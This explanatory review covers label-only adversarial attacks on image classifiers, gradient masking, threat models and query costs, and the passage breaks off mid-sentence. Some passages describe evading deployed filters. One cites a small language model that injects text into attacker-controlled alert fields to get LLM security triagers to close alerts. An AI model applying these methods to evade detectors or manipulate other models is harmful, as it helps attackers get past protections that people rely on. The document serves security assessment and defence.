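# Reassessing the security of deployed machine learning systems after decision-only attacks

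## Attacks that need only a model's decisions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "panda" or "bus", or a file "harmless" or "malicious". The classifiers in this section are neural networks that take in an image as a list of pixel values and compute one number, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The network divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the border where its answer changes.

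An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer, usually in a way that a person would barely notice. The alteration is called a perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces such attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues later reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that deep networks had the same weakness. The finding puzzled them because these networks did well on new images but failed on altered images that people could not tell from ordinary ones.

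Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, reprint a picture that became famous in the field. GoogLeNet, an image network of 2014, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then shifted the pixel values by 0.007 each, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. They took the direction of each shift from the gradient, which gives for every pixel value how much the network's error would grow if that value rose a little:

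$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here η is the perturbation, ε is the size of the shift in each input, and J is the error that a network with weights θ makes on image x when the correct label is y. The shifts are tiny, but their effects add up. In a purely linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output changes by εmn, so for a fixed ε the change grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs.

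Researchers compare attacks by measuring how far the perturbed input is from the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and L2 is the straight-line distance. They warned that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. Most figures below are the average squared change per pixel value, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values.

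### Four kinds of attack

The panda attack requires the network's weights, since nobody can compute the exact gradient without them. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) challenged the hope that keeping the weights on a private server would therefore make a system safe. They sorted attacks by what the attacker needs, and listed a simple defence against each of the kinds that other researchers had mostly studied.

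| Kind of attack | What the attacker needs | How it works | Defence they listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's internals | Follow the gradient towards a wrong answer | Mask the gradients |
| Score-based | The model's scores | Estimate the gradient from changes in the scores | Add randomness, or train the model so that scores stay flat around each example |
| Transfer-based | Information about the training data | Build a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the real one | Train the model on adversarial examples from several substitutes |
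| Decision-based | The final answer | Search directly for small perturbations that keep the answer wrong | None |

They objected that the attacks in the first three rows are easy to defend against, and that these defences make the evidence hard to interpret. When an attack fails, an assessor cannot easily tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak, and for this reason researchers had already declared networks robust too early. An attack that uses only the model's answers removes much of this doubt, because an operator can withhold weights and scores but must return answers to provide the service.

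Later papers use other names for the fourth kind. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, treats "hard-label" and "decision-based" as synonyms. The broader term "black-box" covers both attackers who see scores and those who see only labels, so a claim that a system withstood black-box attacks doesn't specify whether the attackers could see scores.

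Attacks that used only labels existed before 2017. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a substitute model on a small set of images, 100 handwritten digits in some experiments, that they had labeled by querying the target model. They then shifted each image slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's score for its label, queried the target for new labels, and retrained the substitute. After several rounds, the substitute's decision boundary roughly matched the target's. Adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled a model on the MetaMind platform 84.24% of the time. With 800 queries each, the rates for models on Amazon's and Google's platforms were 96.19% and 88.94%.

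These were digit classifiers that the platforms had trained for the researchers' own accounts. In the Amazon and Google tests, the team allowed a large perturbation, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Brendel and colleagues counted the method as a variant of the transfer attack. They objected that it suits data in which members of a class look much alike, and that nobody had shown it working on varied photographs such as those in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

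### The Boundary Attack

NIST credits the Boundary Attack as the first decision-based method. It starts from an input that already fools the model, however different that input looks from the original image, and moves towards the original. Almost all earlier attacks start at the original and look for a small change that fools the model.

1. Find a starting point. If any wrong answer will do, draw a random value for every pixel, and repeat until the model's answer differs from its answer on the original. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, take any image that the model already puts in that class.
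2. Take a random sideways step. Draw Gaussian noise for every pixel value, scale it to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original, and project the result onto a sphere around the original, so that the distance does not change.
3. Query the model. If the new point no longer gets a wrong answer, discard it and draw another step.
4. If the answer is still wrong, move a little way straight towards the original, cutting the distance by a fraction ε. Keep the new point only if the answer stays wrong.
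5. Adjust δ and ε to suit the recent success rates, and go back to the second step.

The rule for δ comes from geometry. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all small sideways steps from a point on it land on each side. If the model still gives the wrong answer after half or more of the steps, the attack can take longer ones. If it does so after far fewer, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary and δ has to shrink. The attack also raises or lowers the inward fraction ε according to how often inward steps succeed. Progress gets harder near the original, and the attack has converged once ε reaches zero.

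This loop uses no scores or gradients. Each query returns a single bit indicating whether the output is wrong, and the attacker defines "wrong". It can mean any label other than the correct one, one chosen label, or a high enough error rate in a speech transcript, provided the attacker can find one input to start from. In one run, Brendel and colleagues started with a photograph of a dalmatian and changed it step by step towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person saw only the cat, but the network still labelled the image "dalmatian".

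### How close it got, and at what price

The team compared the attack with three gradient-based ones on networks that were standard at the time. The fast gradient sign method is the panda attack. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest border, and repeats. Carlini-Wagner runs a long numerical optimisation. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. Any wrong label counts as success. The distances are medians over 250 ImageNet pictures, and 1.0e-07 means 0.0000001. A forward pass is one prediction, which an outsider gets with one query. A backward pass is one computation of the gradient. The pass counts are averages over 20 pictures.

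| Attack | Median squared distance | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1.0e-06 | not given | not given |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2.2e-07 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0e-07 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 7.5e-08 | 7 | 37 |

The attack that used only labels beat Carlini-Wagner, and its squared distance was a third larger than DeepFool's, or about 15% larger in plain distance. The win over Carlini-Wagner probably means little, since the team ran that attack at its default settings. It seems safer to conclude that labels alone brought an attacker about as close to the original as gradients did. The same held for the other networks and data sets in the comparison, where the label-only attack's squared distance stayed within a factor of two of the best attack's.

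The attack took about 1.2 million queries for one picture when run until it stopped improving, which few attackers would need to do. A squared distance of 1.0e-07 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than a tenth of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so saving the picture as one could round away much of the perturbation. Brendel and colleagues pointed out that far fewer queries produced changes that were almost impossible to see. Later methods reduced the number further, typically to under 1,000 according to NIST.

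### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

Gradient masking means making a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making its answers more robust. The standard example is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, offered as a remedy that needed no change to a network's architecture. They added a "temperature" T to the softmax, where z stands for the logits:

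$$\mathrm{softmax}(z,T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens the scores out, and a low one pushes the top score towards 1. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its scores for every training image. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". The defender then trains a second network of the same shape on those scores, at the same temperature, and deploys it at a temperature of 1.

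Papernot and colleagues hoped that the second network would be smoother, so that a small change to the input would move the output less. In their tests, distillation cut the success rate of the attack they used from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10^30.

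In defensive distillation, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T during training, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger. When the model is used, this division is removed and the large logits go straight into the softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that training at a temperature of 100 raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. With logits this large, the softmax returns almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for all others, and the gradient of the output becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Attacks that follow this gradient then fail, although the decision boundary may have hardly moved.

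Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T again before computing the gradient, made two smaller changes to the attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images. In their longer paper, they reached 100% with stronger attacks. They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between it and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Those repairs required someone to work out why the gradients vanished, which the Boundary Attack does not require. When Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks, the fast gradient sign method failed outright, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Its median squared distance rose from 3.6e-03 to 4.2e-03 on MNIST and from 5.6e-06 to 1.3e-05 on CIFAR-10. They called the sizes "fairly similar". That is a little generous for CIFAR-10, where the squared distance more than doubled and the distance itself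 grew by about half. Still, the typical change remained below one step of an 8-bit image, so distillation gave little protection. The substitute attack of 2016 also got past distillation, at every temperature that Papernot and colleagues tried.

Masking turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences held against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masking, through randomness, operations without a usable gradient, or computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of these completely and one in part. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples and kept accuracies of 47% and 15% under attack. Athalye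 and colleagues found no sign that these modest accuracies came from masking.

Decision-only attacks also gave assessors a warning sign that a model's robustness tests may be unreliable. An attacker with full access to a model can do everything that an attacker who sees only its labels can do, so attacks that use gradients should work at least as well as decision-only ones. If a decision-only attack does better, the gradients are probably masked and the developer's own tests probably overstate the model's robustness. This makes decision-only attacks worth running even on a model whose weights will never be released.

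### The tests on Clarifai

The Boundary Attack results so far came from networks on the researchers' own machines. Brendel and colleagues also tested the attack on models they could not inspect, from Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition over the internet. One model recognised more than 500 brands and another more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with the names, but the team withheld the scores and gave the attack only the top name. They cropped each picture to 100 by 100 pixels, checked that Clarifai identified it correctly, and counted the attack as successful when Clarifai gave the altered picture a different name or none.

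The attack worked, but it usually needed larger changes than on the ImageNet networks. For a few pictures, such as logos of Shell and SAP, the squared distance was again around 1e-07. For most it was between 1e-03 and 1e-02, which is roughly 100 to 300 times as large in unsquared distance. These larger changes left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures, though most altered images still looked nearly identical to the originals.

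It is unclear why Clarifai's models resisted the attack better. The paper presents five examples per model and no success rate over a larger sample, so it shows that the attack could succeed against a commercial model but gives little evidence of how often. The attack also only had to make a logo go unrecognised, which is easier than making the model name a celebrity of the attacker's choice.

### What secrecy no longer supports

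An attacker who can make enough queries needs only the model's decisions, which the operator has to return. After 2017, operators could no longer claim that a system was secure just because its weights were on a private server, the service returned no scores, and outsiders didn't have the training data.

Keeping a model's weights secret still offers some protection. On ResNet-50, DeepFool needed 44 passes through the network and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million, and an operator may be able to notice or limit that many queries. But a claim that this protects a system needs evidence of how much effort an attack takes and how well the operator monitors queries, which the secrecy of the weights doesn't provide.

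The paper gives less evidence of danger to deployed systems than its list of examples might suggest. Brendel and colleagues named self-driving cars, face identification and the voice assistants Alexa and Cortana as systems that show outsiders only their decisions, but they tested none of these. A car seems a much harder target than an online service. The attacker has to alter a physical sign or road instead of exact pixel values, can hardly show the camera thousands of variants, and may not learn what the classifier decided. The team also reported no experiment in which Clarifai or anyone else was watching for long runs of nearly identical images. And because researchers ran the attack, the experiments don't show whether someone committing fraud would choose it over an easier method.

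How much weight to give such attacks is still a matter of judgement. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes the decision-only attacker as the most realistic threat model. NIST notes that researchers have demonstrated many evasion attacks only in research settings. It also recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. One detector is too little evidence to establish how common query attacks are, but a test for tiny perturbations alone would not have covered these attackers' methods.

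## Who can query the system and what it reveals

Researchers who ran the Boundary Attack on their own networks could send as many images as they liked, get each answer immediately, and fail without consequences. Few deployed systems give outsiders all three, so an assessor needs a threat model, which is a written statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and resources. Without one, a finding such as "fooled after 10,000 queries" is hard to use, since sending that many queries may take an afternoon against one product and be infeasible against another.

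"Black-box" and similar terms are too loose to describe who can query a system and what it reveals. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences and found the same terms applied to very different attackers. A "black-box" attacker knew nothing in one paper and owned models trained for the same task in another. They advise researchers to drop the "box" terms and to state, for each component of a system, what the attacker knows about it and whether the attacker can read, change or only query it.

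### Queries, replies and the attacker's own data

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by four assumptions about the attacker. Each row lists the options from least to most helpful for the attacker.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Interactive queries | None; some or unlimited |
| Feedback from each query | Top label only; scores for the top few classes; scores for every class |
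| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's training data; partial overlap; same distribution |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

"Interactive" means that the attacker can try inputs and see the replies before sending the one meant for the actual attack. An attacker who has enough suitable images can prepare a transfer attack privately and save the real queries for the end. Overlap refers to the kinds of inputs and labels, so the attacker doesn't need the same files. Suya and colleagues record pretrained models separately because someone with no data can download a model trained on similar images.

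Under this scheme, the Boundary Attack needs interactive access to the system and only the labels it returns, but no data. The substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues needs the same access and labels, plus a few images similar to the target's training images.

The scheme gives 24 combinations, because feedback matters only to attackers who can query. Published attacks covered 12 of them. None were for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most relevant case in practice. An assessor therefore learns little about a product's security from finding no published attack for its combination.

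*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the threat models behind the six most studied attacks on AI with the answers of 271 industrial practitioners. Each threat model applied to at least one practitioner's system, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have.

### Limited queries, partial scores and bare labels

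In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much the system's feedback matters to an attacker. They defined three restricted settings and gave a commercial example of each.

- With limited queries, the attacker sees all the scores but runs out of time or money. Clarifai's filter for indecent images charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400.
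- With partial information, the attacker sees scores only for the top few classes, as on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures.
- With labels only, the attacker sees a ranked list of labels without scores, as in Google Photos. The decision-only attacker is the special case in which the list has one entry.

For the limited-query setting, they estimated the gradient from scores. They added a small random pattern to the image, subtracted the same pattern from it, and compared the target label's score on the two results. Averaging over n patterns gives

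$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\left[P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\right]$$

where u is a random pattern, σ is its strength and P is the score for the target label y on image x. Patterns that raise the score pull the estimate in their direction.

When a system returns only its top scores, the target label usually isn't among them at first. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a picture of the target class, as the Boundary Attack does. They alternately moved it closer to the original image and raised the target's score, keeping the target label among the top scores. When the system returned no scores, they made a substitute score by adding random noise to the image 50 times and measuring how well the target label withstood it.

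They tested all three on Inception v3, an image classifier, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target and no pixel value changed by more than 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Hiding that one remaining score increased the number of queries about 54-fold. Most of the increase probably came from the 50 noisy copies used to compute each stand-in score, which suggests that the gap was due more to an inefficient method than to a fundamental limit on the attacker.

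Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. A newer attack that used only labels mostly beat both the 2018 partial-score attack and their own improved partial-score attack. Attackers who see the score of every class still do better, and often get the model to return some wrong label in under 100 queries. But if a service returns a label and one score, an assessor should run label-only attacks as well, because the attack designed to use the score may be weaker.

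Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision. They altered a photograph of a dog until it looked like a photograph of skiers, but the service still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The service had several thousand classes, published no list of them, and returned a varying number of labels per picture. This is good evidence that a large commercial system was open to a targeted attack, though it is one demonstration without a success rate. The team used the partial scores that Google returned, so the result doesn't show whether a decision-only attacker could do the same.

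### Decisions that leak without an API

Even if an operator offers no API (a channel through which other programs can send the system requests), outsiders may still be able to see the system's decisions. They can observe whether a post appears or vanishes, a phone unlocks, a payment clears, or a chatbot refuses, and each outcome gives them roughly the same information as a label.

Such signals are often slow and hard to read, though. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when ordinary users may not know whether, when, or why it acted. One of their examples is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's web pages to steal passwords. To learn its verdict, a phisher would have to subscribe to the security company's product, visit their own page, and wait to see whether the company blocklisted it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial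 Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, which their designers never meant outsiders to query.

Facebook's defences against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe with the help of a co-author at its parent company Meta, have four layers:

1. Automation: the system blocks scripts and bots, including anyone who sends many queries in a short time.
2. Access: it checks whether an account obtained its right to post legitimately, which catches fake and stolen accounts.
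3. Activity: it picks out behaviour unlike that of normal users, such as very fast posting.
4. Application: classifiers examine the content itself for nudity, hate speech and the like.

Most research attacks address only the last layer. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response on another day, because another component chooses whether to remove it, ban the user, show a puzzle, or wait. This makes a Boundary Attack harder to run, since it relies on a changed answer meaning that the image has crossed the decision boundary. The description comes from the operator's side and gives no figures for how many attackers get through, so it explains why a query attack would be difficult but doesn't show that it would fail.

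For each way a decision leaks, the threat model should state how long the signal takes to appear, whether the same input always produces it, and whether an outsider can distinguish the model's decision from other possible causes of the signal.

### Remote services and copies that the attacker owns

The owner of a remote service receives every query and can log queries, charge for them, limit their number, or link them to an account. The owner can do none of this when the attacker has the program or device. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights. The attacker can still query the model without limit.

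Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who extracts the weights from such an app can compute gradients and doesn't need a decision-only attack.

An attacker usually can't test a malicious program on the victim's scanner, so Suya and colleagues use malware as their example of an attack without queries. But if the scanner is on general sale, the attacker can buy the same product and test files on it until one passes. The victim then sees none of the failed attempts. This advantage shrinks if the victim runs a different version, or if the scanner consults its maker's servers, which lets the maker see the tests.

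Even an attacker who holds the device may be limited in how many queries they can make. A phone usually requires a passcode after a few failed face logins, so a thief gets very few tries on a stolen one. The thief can practise for as long as they like on another phone of the same model, registered to a face they control, but the resulting attack may not work on the stolen phone.

### What the attacker wants and risks

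Whether any wrong answer will do, or only a particular one, is part of the attacker's goal. So is the freedom to alter the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, listed five degrees of freedom, from the tightest to the loosest:

- The altered input must look identical to a given original. They searched for a real product where an attacker would need this and found no compelling case.
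- It must keep the content of a given original. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to show that match, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border.
- It must only look unsuspicious, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past both a face recognition camera and the guards.
- It must carry a certain kind of content, such as an advertisement in spam or working code in malware.
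- It can be anything at all, as when a thief holds a mask up to a stolen phone.

The penalty for being caught can matter more than the technical limit on queries. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social network might ban someone the first time they upload a pornographic image. A flagged query (one the system classifies as bad) would then end the attack, but it has no consequence on an offline scanner. How much a ban hinders the attacker depends on how easily they can get another account, which the next section expresses as a cost.

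### Do real attackers search for adversarial examples?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that most research on defences assumed limits that no real attacker observes. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can cover the licence plate or spray it so that it reflects the flash. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood every published attack within its limit on pixel changes. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle made it misclassify the digit after a median of six queries.

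That last trick is a crude decision-only attack. The objection therefore applies to tiny perturbations and elaborate optimisation, but much less to the idea that attackers learn from a system's answers.

Apruzzese and colleagues went further and argued that real attackers mostly guess. Their evidence came from industry:

- The AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.
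- Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that finding an adversarial example is not the expensive part of an attack. The expense lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature. He also asked why a company should give priority to this threat when plenty of commoner attacks already get through.
- The phishing study that NIST recounts is their own. Of the 100 pages they collected, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it, and some simply left the logo out.

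The phishing pages are the best of this evidence, but the researchers deliberately stopped at 100, so that number is not a count of all such pages. More importantly, they looked only at pages the detector could not classify with confidence. A page confidently classified as harmless would never have reached them, and a successful optimised attack would probably produce such a page. It is also hard to tell whether a blur was optimised or guessed. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

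The last case that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, a 2021 contest, can support either side. Contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors passed them, and they could see the detectors' scores. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector. The winners used only 320 queries, but this took two people the full six weeks and deep knowledge of web pages. The fourth-place team used 9,982 queries, sent automatically and probably with little human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts don't reflect the labour an attack requires. By the same logic, automated search was less work for anyone who didn't mind making more queries, and the winners avoided it only because the contest ranked teams by how few they made.

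If attackers choose the cheapest method that works, as the economic argument assumes, they'll turn to automated search when simple tricks stop working and queries are cheap. They can do this without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the economic argument and describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best candidate.

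Simple tricks still worked against phishing detectors. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven published detectors on real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023. Phishpedia, one of the better detectors, missed about 30% of 451,514 pages even with an updated list of logos. The team examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that phishers had recoloured or removed logos, taken out login forms, or written "facebook" in capitals. Some pages got through only because the detector had no record of the brand, so not every miss was a deliberate evasion.

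Simple new attacks also keep appearing. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues made the logo load slowly, so that the detector's screenshot showed only part of it. With a quarter of the logo visible, the detection rates of two leading systems fell to zero. The attack requires no search, and a defence against small perturbations would not stop it.

Trial and error appears to be getting easier to automate. *Visual obfuscation*, a page by Push Security, which sells protection against phishing, describes phishing kits that generate many variations of logos, colours and layouts. The kits don't check these variations against a detector, but an attacker with access to one could add that step.

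A language model can also do the guessing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested models that read security alerts and close those that seem harmless. A small language model wrote text into parts of the record that an intruder controls, saw only the verdict, and tried again, up to eight times against one target and four against the other. Most attempts backfired, with 85% against one model and 81% against the other producing a verdict of malicious. The attack needed no mathematics and little labour, but it was noisy, and the paper suggests treating the noise as a warning sign.

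On this evidence, most attackers use simple tricks, so an assessment that leaves them out misses the most likely attacks. The evidence is much weaker for skilled, strongly motivated attackers, whose successes are the hardest to observe. It seems sensible to test simple tricks on every system and to add automated search where attackers get quick feedback and lose little when an attempt fails.

### Four systems compared

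The entries below are typical cases, and an assessor would need to check each one against the actual product.

| System | Access | Feedback | Penalty | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media image filter | Uploads from an account, all visible to the owner | The post stays or vanishes, perhaps late and for unclear reasons | Lower posting limits or a ban | Show people a forbidden picture that they can still recognise |
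| Offline malware scanner | Unlimited tests on a purchased copy | An immediate verdict of "clean" or "malicious" | None, if the copy can't contact its maker | Get a working malicious program past the victim's scanner |
| Face login on a phone | A few tries on the stolen phone, unlimited practice on another | It unlocks or stays locked | A demand for the passcode | Pass as the phone's owner |
| Language model service | Prompts from an account, all visible to the operator | An answer or a refusal, often with an explanation | Suspension of the account | Get a harmful answer, in any wording |

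The scanner's answers are fast, consistent and private, so it comes closest to the conditions under which researchers developed decision-only attacks. An assessor should assume that an attacker can run a very long search. The difficulty for the attacker is changing the file without breaking the program.

A search over thousands of nearly identical uploads is a poor model of the threat to the image filter, because the attacker gets few tries and can make large, visible changes. Crops, borders and overlays therefore deserve more of the testing time. But if an attacker has found a similar filter to practise on, how closely it matches the real one matters more than the number of uploads.

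With face login, the attacker needs the system to identify them as the owner and has only a few attempts. The useful measurement is how often a disguise that works on a practice phone also works on a different phone at the first attempt.

The language model service returns far more than one bit. Even a refusal may reveal which part of a request caused it, and a partial answer shows the attacker how close they are to succeeding. The operator sees every attempt, including those its safeguards block, so the threat model has to include how many accounts an attacker can open and how soon the operator would link them.

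## What an attack costs

To estimate the cost of an attack under a given threat model, an assessor needs the number of queries a suitable attack makes, the share the system flags, the price and response time of a query, and the penalty for a flag. Published experiments give starting estimates of the number of queries and the share flagged, but prices and penalties depend on the product.

### How query counts fell

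The Boundary Attack takes random steps and discards the ones that fail, so many of its queries contribute little. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright put the failures to use as well. Their attack, HopSkipJump, starts from an image that already gets a wrong answer and repeats these moves:

1. Run a binary search on the line between this image and the original, until the image sits almost on the decision boundary.
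2. Add small random patterns to it, 100 in the first round and more in later ones, and query each result.
3. Add up the patterns that kept the answer wrong and subtract the ones that did not.
4. Step in the resulting direction, halving the step until the model gives a wrong answer, and go back to the binary search.

The third move estimates the direction of the gradient from yes-or-no answers:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

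Here x is the image on the boundary, u is one of B random patterns, δ is its strength, and φ is +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 9.75 from the original after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 36.86. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a distance of 10 changes a typical pixel value by about 7 out of 255.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) attacks a model without estimating gradients. It limits the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ distance) and shifts every value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find out which values to raise and which to lower. RayS starts by raising all of them, then reverses the direction of the change in large blocks of the image, then in smaller ones. Before it measures how far a new pattern must go to fool the model, it tests the pattern once at the shortest distance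 that has worked so far. If the model answers correctly, the pattern can't be an improvement and RayS skips it. With no value allowed to change by more than 0.05, RayS fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of 1,000 images within 10,000 queries, while HopSkipJump fooled it on 19.9%.

When a pattern passes this test, RayS still runs a binary search of about ten queries to measure its distance. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, pointed out that the attacker only has to know which of two patterns is better. The attacker tests both at the same distance, and if only one fools the model, that one is better. If each pattern has an even chance of success at the chosen distance, the two results differ half the time, so a comparison takes two rounds on average, or four queries. In their test on ResNet-50, ADBA needed a median of 273 queries, compared with 721 for RayS.

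*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) names ADBA as the previous best attack of this type and improves on ADBA's starting point. The newer method derives its first pattern from the image's frequencies, which takes no queries. It then reverses regions that follow this pattern instead of equal blocks, so a single change is less likely to mix helpful and harmful shifts.

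For attacks that minimise the L2 distance, much of the recent reduction in queries comes from substitute models. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients from substitutes as hints and weights each one by how well it works on the target. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. With two substitutes, its attack reached a mean distance of 9.91 on the network Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJump was still at 11.65 after 10,000. Without substitutes, its basic method was at 46.60 after 2,000 queries, slightly worse than HopSkipJump. An assessor should therefore use the 9.91 figure only if the threat model gives the attacker suitable substitutes.

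The same team attacked CLIP, a larger model trained on pictures and captions. Within 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 78.8% of images when it used two substitute models and on 30.7% when it used none.

Forcing one particular wrong answer takes more queries, partly because the attacker must first find a direction that leads to the chosen class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *GuidedRay* that, on ImageNet, directions taken from unrelated pictures reached the chosen class 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for directions taken from pictures of that class. Their attack makes many varied directions from pictures of the chosen class and checks each with one query. It had a higher success rate than five other attacks at every budget they tried, from 500 to 5,000 queries.

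### Why one attack has several query counts

The Boundary Attack needs 1.2 million queries against ResNet-50 in one paper and 4,555 in another, but the larger figure is for a far stricter goal. It comes from Brendel and colleagues, who let the attack run until it stopped improving. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports the median number of queries needed to get within an L2 distance of 10 of the original image. In the same units, Brendel and colleagues reached a distance of about 0.12, roughly 80 times closer.

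Query counts for the same attack can differ even when the distance matches. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the Boundary Attack was still at a distance of 31.95 after 5,000 queries, although Debenedetti and colleagues got it to 10 with fewer. Different images, starting points or settings may explain this. The version of the target model matters too. Chen and Gu reported a median of 296 queries for RayS on ResNet-50, while Wang and colleagues found 721 with the same limit of 0.05 and the same budget. Wang and colleagues used newer weights for the network, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

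Published query counts are most reliable for comparing attacks within one experiment. To learn how many queries an attack needs against a particular system, an assessor should run the best suitable attack on that system, at the perturbation size the threat model allows.

### Queries that draw a flag

The attacks so far aim to reduce the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues objected that this is the wrong target for systems that look for bad content. An ordinary holiday photo costs the uploader almost nothing, but a picture that the filter flags can cost them the account. They proposed this measure:

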